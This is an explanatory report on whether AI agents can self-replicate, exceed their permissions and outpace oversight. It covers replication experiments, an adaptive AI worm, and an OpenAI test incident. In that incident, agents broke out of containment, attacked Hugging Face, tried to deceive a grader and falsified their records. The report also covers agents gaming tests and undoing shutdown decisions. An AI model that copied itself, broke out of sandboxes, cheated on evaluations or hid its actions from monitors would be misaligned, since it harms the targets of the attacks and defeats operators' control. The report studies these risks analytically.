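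Ellery acknowledges that guarding against runaway replication requires several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored. Until these have been tested, operators could stop the growth early and inspect the factories. By his figures, the delay would be small. If they paused for a year at 243 factories, they would reach 1.6 million after seven and a half years instead of six and a half.

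## Can AI software copy itself and keep running?

Supporters of a ban worry about AI software that can spread without help, and people who think bans are futile expect it to arrive anyway. An AI agent that spreads in this way has to do four things:

1. obtain computing power, by renting a machine or breaking into one;
2. obtain a copy of the weights;
3. start a working copy on the new machine, with its supporting software;
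4. persist, which means that the copy keeps running and making further copies while people try to remove it.

Researchers have watched agents take over machines, copy weights and start working copies, though always under favourable conditions. They know much less about persistence.

### Early tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models could make running copies of themselves, Llama-3.1-70B in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study, points out that both were weaker than the best models of the time and that the research had statistical gaps. The copies also ran on a separate filesystem, so the models didn't have to break into anything.

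In 2025, a second Fudan study gave a smaller Qwen model direct access to the machine it was to copy itself to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 70% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the stages separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in about 20 families, and tried it on five leading models in 2025. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it.

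A model can also do well on separate tasks but usually fail to complete them all in a row. According to Air and colleagues, success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four 13% of the time.

### Palisade's test on deliberately weak servers

In May 2026, Air and colleagues published an experiment they had carried out for Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown a model breaking into a machine and installing a full copy of itself there.

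Each run of the main test used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other held a web application in which the researchers had planted a single, easily exploited weakness. They told the agent which machine to attack and asked it to install everything a copy would need, including the weights, the software to run them and its own instructions. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. These are the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The number before "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters.

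| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 in 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 in 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 in 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 in 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 in 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 in 36 | 33% |
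| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 in 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 in 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 in 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 in 48 | 33% |

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models on servers they control, so those agents could not copy themselves, and Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% is the rate at which Opus 4.6 could set up another company's model. If Opus started a chain of copies this way, every later generation would be a Qwen agent, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 19% of the time on the same target. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to get its weights off its developer's servers, which this experiment didn't test, and then find machines powerful enough to run them.

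Counting refusals as failures lowers some of these figures a lot. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and including those runs lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Breaking into the target was often easier than getting a copy to run on it. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 took control about as often and usually produced a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64% of its runs, but most of those attempts failed later, often before its helper agent had found the model files. Much of the recent progress has therefore come in installing and starting the copy, which is ordinary computer administration that developers can hardly train out of a model they sell to programmers.

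The researchers also tested whether copies could make copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, where the targets had different weaknesses. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with no further human help. The researchers then stopped it. One successful chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would succeed, and Palisade had arranged in advance for each copy to find its next target.

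### A week on a network of 33 machines

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The machines were Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers planted weaknesses common in real company networks.

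On average the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Its longest line reached seven generations. (The paper also says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is what one gets by dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses.)

Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there almost nine times in ten, far more often than Palisade's Qwen agents did. This is probably in part because a copy didn't always have to include the model. Machines with a suitable GPU, the kind of chip AI models usually run on, received the model's weights. Weaker machines received only the agent software, which sent requests to an infected machine that had the model. These smaller copies work only while they can reach such a machine, so defenders could disable many of them by first removing the worm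 from the machines that have the model.

The worm also avoids the rent that a self-funding agent has to pay. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $168 to $336 a week, which would take most or all of the blog-writing agent's earnings.

The worm also read public security notices while it was running and exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Companies often take months to install a patch. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw whose patch had been available for months. A worm that turned each new notice into an attack within days would leave companies much less time to install patches.

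Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding because they didn't want to help criminals. Their experiment therefore measures how far such a worm can spread in a week, but provides little evidence of how long it would survive if people were hunting for it.

### Cheap household devices

Powerful GPUs are scarce, and their owners tend to look after them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a replicator could manage without them. Their study, which Anthropic published on 12 October, had three main results:

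- A 9B model got itself or another copy running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists Macs, gaming graphics cards and small computer boards among them.
- They split a 26B model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), it produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. That comes to roughly 25,000 English words a day.
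- They tested copying on eight simulated Android devices in a closed network. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials. No other open-weight model they tried completed the whole cycle.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the simulated devices in the copying test required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. No model in the study both ran on cheap devices and completed the copying test.

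Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the free operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. He is right that nothing replicated on real household devices. But the set-up can't have guaranteed success if only one of the open-weight models passed the test.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Reuters, in a report published by The Straits Times as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, presented this estimate as a warning that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then. Matching GLM-5.2 would only mean passing the simplified test. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

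According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, a 9B model's success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations when each generation could read notes left by earlier ones. The gain came from the notes, so a population of copies might improve this way without anybody training a new model. If spreading became easier by the same proportion, an R of 0.6 (an average of 0.6 new copies per existing copy) would rise to about 1.1, though nobody has measured that.

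### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade's outbreak simulator projects about 13,000 copies after twelve hours, assuming there is always another target. Starting from one copy, that takes between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. Palisade's chain across four machines took about 54 minutes per copy, so the simulator's figure is roughly what would happen if every copy kept up that pace and never failed.

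The number of copies depends heavily on how often attempts fail. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs on the first target. At that rate, twelve hours would produce about 47 copies, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones. At Qwen3.5-122B's 6% success rate on the third step, the same period would produce two.

Over longer periods, removal matters more. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would give an agent time for 268 attempts at 54 minutes each. Multiplying the attempts by the chance of success gives R:

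| Chance of success per attempt | Removed after 2 hours | Removed after 1 day | Removed after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.75 | 8.9 | 89 |
| 6% | 0.13 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 (hypothetical) | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The R of 89 is based on a success rate measured on servers that the researchers had weakened and pointed out to the agent. On the internet, an agent would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this at scale. With ten days per copy, the outbreak would need about one success in every 268 attempts to sustain itself. Nobody knows whether today's agents could achieve that rate, or how many attempts they could make at once.

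Suitable machines also run out as copies spread. If half of them already have a copy, an attempt on one chosen at random is half as likely to produce a new copy, so R halves. In the average run by Guan and colleagues, the original and its copies made 20.4 new copies in total, an average of about 0.95 for each of the 21.4 instances. In any closed network, the average over a whole outbreak is below 1, even if nobody removes a copy.

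The household replicator would be much slower. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to double in a matter of days, which gives defenders more time but not necessarily enough. La Nouvelle Tribune reports some useful figures for the Mirai worm. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a steady rate, the average one lasts 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without. The reproduction number is then

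R = 0.69 × L / T

where L is how long an average copy lasts and T is the doubling time when nobody interferes, both in days. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

For a replicator that doubles every five days, R would be about 0.8 with quarantine and 1.4 without, so quarantine would end the outbreak. If it doubled every three days, R would be 1.3 even with quarantine. An estimate of "days" is therefore too vague to show whether quarantine would work. Mirai was also fairly easy to clear, because restarting a device removed it. Software that survived a restart would probably last longer.

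On the other hand, a copy spread over 15 boxes is fragile. At the quarantine rate, it would lose almost three boxes a day, so it would need spares or a constant supply of new boxes to keep running. That would leave it less time to make copies.

### Planted weaknesses and conspicuous transfers

Security experts were not very impressed by Palisade's targets. One of them, O'Reilly, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues largely concede the point. Their servers had none of the monitoring and filtering that a real company would use, and the applications exposed login details, which real ones rarely do. Guan and colleagues built a more realistic network, but they also planted the weaknesses. Using a smaller model does not answer this objection, and may strengthen it if the model is worse at breaking in.

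The experts also argue in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs.

The copy of Qwen3.5-122B that Palisade used takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes 16 minutes over a one-gigabit office connection, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An ordinary office might well notice a transfer that large, but a company that works with AI might not, because its staff regularly move large models around. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site, as an ordinary developer would, instead of copying them from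 its own machine.

This objection applies much less to smaller models. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in half a byte, a 26B model needs about 13 gigabytes. Split across 15 TV boxes, that is under one gigabyte per box, less than many people download to watch a film. But the boxes then have to exchange data for every token they produce. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers think this traffic, and the transfers themselves, could reveal a replicator. A replicator could copy itself more slowly to avoid attention, but a longer doubling time lowers its R.

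An agent can also copy itself without transferring a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents whose identity is a small set of text files, and which use a model that somebody else provides. Such an agent only has to copy the files, though it still depends on the model's provider. The experts' objection is therefore strongest for a large model in a well-monitored network, and much weaker for small models in people's homes, where hardly anyone watches the traffic.

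### Replicators in the wild, and a test that would settle it

None of these researchers reports finding a self-sustaining AI replicator in the wild. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote about small ones as a future possibility. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not an example either, because their weights never left OpenAI's computers. The experiments of 2026 tested whether agents could spread when people had set them up to do so, which is a separate question from whether an agent would copy itself without being told to.

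A working replicator would have many devices to run on. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices run by ordinary malware, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If all of them were as capable as the boxes Anthropic bought, they could run about 130,000 copies of its split model, each at 0.39 tokens per second.

To settle the question, researchers would have to remove the favourable conditions. They could build an isolated duplicate of a real company's network, with its usual patches and monitoring and no planted weaknesses, and hire a security team to look for intruders. The agent would start on one machine and have to find its own targets, and every copy would have to get its computing power from machines the agents had taken over. If R stayed above 1 for several generations while suitable machines were still available, AI replicators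 could sustain themselves against ordinary defences. If it stayed below 1, researchers would know roughly how much more capable the agents would have to become, and could repeat the test with newer models.

A test on household devices would need real devices with their normal protection, and the same small model would have to both run on them and direct the copying. As an easier first step, researchers can give the newest small models Anthropic's simplified test at the start of 2027 and check Zhou and Freeman's prediction that one of them will match GLM-5.2.

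## Do AI agents exceed their permissions, and do operators notice?

Researchers have given agents ordinary work to see whether they copy themselves without being told to. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that agents can break rules for weeks before their operators understand what is happening.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models on a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs services across many machines and starts more copies of a service on request. The researchers told each agent that it was one of these services and gave it one of two jobs, without mentioning replication:

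- In the load job, requests arrived faster than the service could handle them, and the agent had to get it back to a healthy state. Two extra copies were enough.
- In the threat job, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process shut copies down to save resources. The agent could add copies to the group that was shrinking, or "escape" by setting up a separate group.

Each model did each job ten times. The overuse rate is the share of trials in which the agent made more copies than the job required.

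| Model | Load job: overuse | Load job: copies in ten trials | Threat job: escapes | Threat job: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 44 | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 38 | 10% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 20% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 40% | 90% |
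| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 11 | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. But a model's record on one job poorly predicted its record on the other. Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies every time under load and never under threat, while Claude Sonnet 4 did almost the reverse. Ten trials is also very few, since a model that never made too many copies in ten trials could still do so about a quarter of the time. And a model that rarely makes too many copies can still make a very large number when it does. GPT-4o made too many only once under load, but it made at least 20 in that trial if it made at most two in each of the other nine.

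The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models more restrained. Qwen3-32B's overuse rate was lower with reasoning under load, but higher under threat. Yet the paper's composite risk score for the threat job is higher without reasoning, at 0.85. Under the paper's formula, that version's 40% overuse rate can't produce a score above 0.70, so the table probably swaps the two versions' scores.

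In a variation on the load job, the researchers told agents not to use any cluster resources. This made the job almost impossible, because it ruled out the usual remedy of making copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, and o4-mini did so in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Neither ever finished the job. Qwen3-32B, run without reasoning, ignored the ban in nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten, according to Zhang and colleagues' table, although their text says the Claude models complied perfectly. Its overuse rate was still zero because it made only the two copies the job needed, so that rate doesn't show whether an agent obeyed the ban.

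When the researchers added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They interpret this as a worrying sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial is far too small to support that.

Zhang and colleagues define replication as an agent putting a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines without supervision. But they counted a trial as replication once the agent had got the cluster to start one more copy of its service, which is much easier because Kubernetes does the copying. The Claude and GPT models stayed on their developers' servers, so those copies contained no weights. Under load, a human administrator would probably have ordered more copies too. The threat job is more troubling because the agents were undoing a decision to save resources, although their instructions more or less asked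 them to.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier assessment from the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, uses the same definition but reaches a less alarming conclusion. It sorts 18 models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone for models that need stronger safeguards, and a red zone for models whose development or use should stop. On self-replication, most models were green, some reasoning models were yellow, and none were red. The yellow ratings are some evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models restrained. The Agent Matrix study's four authors all worked on this assessment too, so neither is an independent check on the other. Both predate the models of 2026.

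### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves that its attack worked by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and no permission to communicate with one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal package store.

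OpenAI reconstructed the sequence in a technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
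| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the messages |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported |
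| 10–11 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins, then ran commands on the company's servers | OpenAI still did not know |
| 13 July | Lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut them off |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
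| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the test down | OpenAI connected the two attacks, told Hugging Face and went public |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and took four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data.

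The agents never copied their own weights elsewhere. They had little need to, because OpenAI was already starting more of them than any replicator in the experiments had made of itself. But they did pass on information. New agents found the board, read it and joined in. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Zhou and Freeman had found that such notes could make later generations of copies more successful. An operator who deletes every copy of an agent but leaves its notes may therefore soon face the same behaviour again.

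### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

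Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others, so survival doesn't seem to have been the aim. One weighed its large remaining budget against the value to the group and decided that sacrifice was rational. Others agreed only after considerable pressure from their peers.

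Impossible tasks played a large part in starting this. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. On such programs, the agents couldn't succeed without breaking the rules, like the agents in Shanghai that had to restore a service without using any resources.

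### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI finally found out because of an alert about a different attack, this one on its own systems. It had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The best chance to prevent the attack came two weeks earlier, on 27 June. Responders saw agents using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network, but let the test continue. When the store failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using a message board in May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and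 governance.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it did not run this monitor on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

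Monitors also depend on accurate records. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% falsified small parts as an experiment. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated grader, not people, but the false records could still mislead a person who relied on them later.

### Lost control or a badly designed test

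OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The agents got around technical barriers, organised themselves and attacked another company, and nobody had told them to. They were also hard to correct, and were back on the internet two days after OpenAI rebuilt the package store.

People had failed to direct or correct these agents for weeks, but stopping them was easier once OpenAI understood what was happening. Staff began ending the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. Finding every running version of the research model took longer, and OpenAI shut down the last one on 29 July.

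The other reading is that operators deserve the blame, because OpenAI gave persistent agents a hacking test with impossible tasks, removed their usual safeguards and connected them all to a shared service with security flaws. OpenAI's later experiments support this reading, since its normal instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If the same reduction had applied to the attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700, and so few might not have drawn others in.

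But the test alone doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Its instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Some refused to take part for that reason. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a fellow agent gave it permission, although neither agent was authorized to attack.

The behaviour had already appeared outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through the package store. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software but obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

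Other evidence suggests that the problem affects more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Wijk and colleagues also cite reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

The agents got out because containment was poor, and so many tried to because their tasks were impossible. Neither fact explains why they carried on after recognising that they shouldn't, which probably has more to do with their training. Better tests would therefore prevent some incidents but wouldn't remove the tendency, and many tasks in ordinary work also turn out to be impossible.

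### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Researchers could put the same model in an equally insecure environment and change one condition at a time. They could give some agents only solvable tasks and others impossible tasks, with a clear way to report them and stop without penalty. If break-ins almost disappeared in both groups, the test's design would be mostly to blame. If agents still broke in when they could report the task and stop, better test design would not be enough. A third group could do office work with OpenAI's normal safeguards on, which would show how much of this behaviour customers might encounter.

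Between 13 and 19 July, agents at OpenAI gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets. The company says they used this access to pursue their test tasks, and that one captured a flag three minutes before staff began stopping the runs. An outside investigator could also use that week's records to check whether any agent looked for model weights, tried to survive the shutdown or hid from people as well as from the grader. Any of these would be much stronger evidence of a threat to human control than cheating on a test.

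Wijk and colleagues could not settle this, because OpenAI had agreed to an investigation that ended on 13 July and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full independent inquiry should answer both questions, among others, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

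The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which were too long for three people to get through. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They couldn't question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Repeating the incident under controlled conditions would require OpenAI to bring that model back, or researchers to find another that behaves the same way.

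## Does self-improvement outrun human oversight?

OpenAI took about ten weeks to understand what its agents were doing, counting from the first note in the package store to the shutdown. If models improve quickly enough, a delay like that could let a model help build its successor and be replaced before people understand what it was doing.

Whether that could happen soon depends on what "self-improvement" means. People use the word for three different things:

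- Tool rewriting: an agent changes the software around a fixed model, such as its tools and instructions.
- Research assistance: AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, and people do the rest.
- A closed loop: AI systems find, test and install each improvement, and the next round begins without anybody's help.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's help with research as evidence of a closed loop, in which the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. AI can do more and more of the work without closing the loop. Such a loop could run through many agents, automatic tests and large computers, and needn't involve one program rewriting itself.

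### Tool rewriting in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are nearly impossible to find for real software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing:

1. The archive starts with a single coding agent.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
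3. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests a change, which the parent makes to its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because some of the best agents descended from them.

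The language model never changed, and the agents couldn't edit the fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by the success of all their descendants, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools in the middle of a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces the improvements. But an agent that changes only its software still depends on the model it runs on.

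Tool rewriting is fairly easy to supervise because every change is code that a person can read. But a rewrite can still score well on a badly chosen test without fixing the problem. In one side experiment, researchers wanted to stop an agent from claiming that it had used tools when it hadn't. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed false claims.

### When each improvement comes faster than the last

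*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion if improvements become harder to find. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would unquestionably follow from building such a machine.

Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, so the effort put in each month is proportional to the quality of the software. To double quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the software doing the work is now twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes

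2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Five doublings, or a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 8.5 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 24 months | 31 years |

If r is 2, the formula gives infinite quality after about three and a half years. Quality can't be infinite, so some factor missing from the formula would have to limit it before then.

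Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. That would be the borderline case if AI did all the research. Since people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues also examine how much a better model adds to research. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research output by at least 15%.

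They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point, and think even this is probably too high. Anthropic's staff reported producing four times as much with AI, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate also measures the work of researchers, which is only one input to research.

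The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing faster than people assumed, r is lower.

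### Chips, experiments and other bottlenecks

The simple formula leaves out the need for computing power. Researchers have to test an idea for a better model by training something, so ten times as many ideas won't help much if everyone is waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. Nobody has established to what extent cleverer researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

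Suppose running experiments takes 40% of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long as before, which makes it only 2.2 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, the project would be at most 2.5 times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. It suggests that automation may produce a burst of rapid progress that fades once the easy parts are done.

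Some better algorithms may also work well only on very large computers, so an AI research programme could discover them quickly but have to wait years for the chips to use them. But better models earn more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. This feedback loop would be slower than one that only improves software, because building data centres takes longer than changing code.

These bottlenecks make an overnight intelligence explosion much less likely. They do less to protect human oversight, because even doubling the speed of research halves the time available to check each model.

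### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave the first detailed figures on how much Claude contributes to its own development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a measure of automation that Anthropic added in September. OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures up to October. The last row of the table comes from METR, which used Anthropic's internal data.

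| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude's average speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, in Mint |
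| Agents' success on OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | OpenAI |
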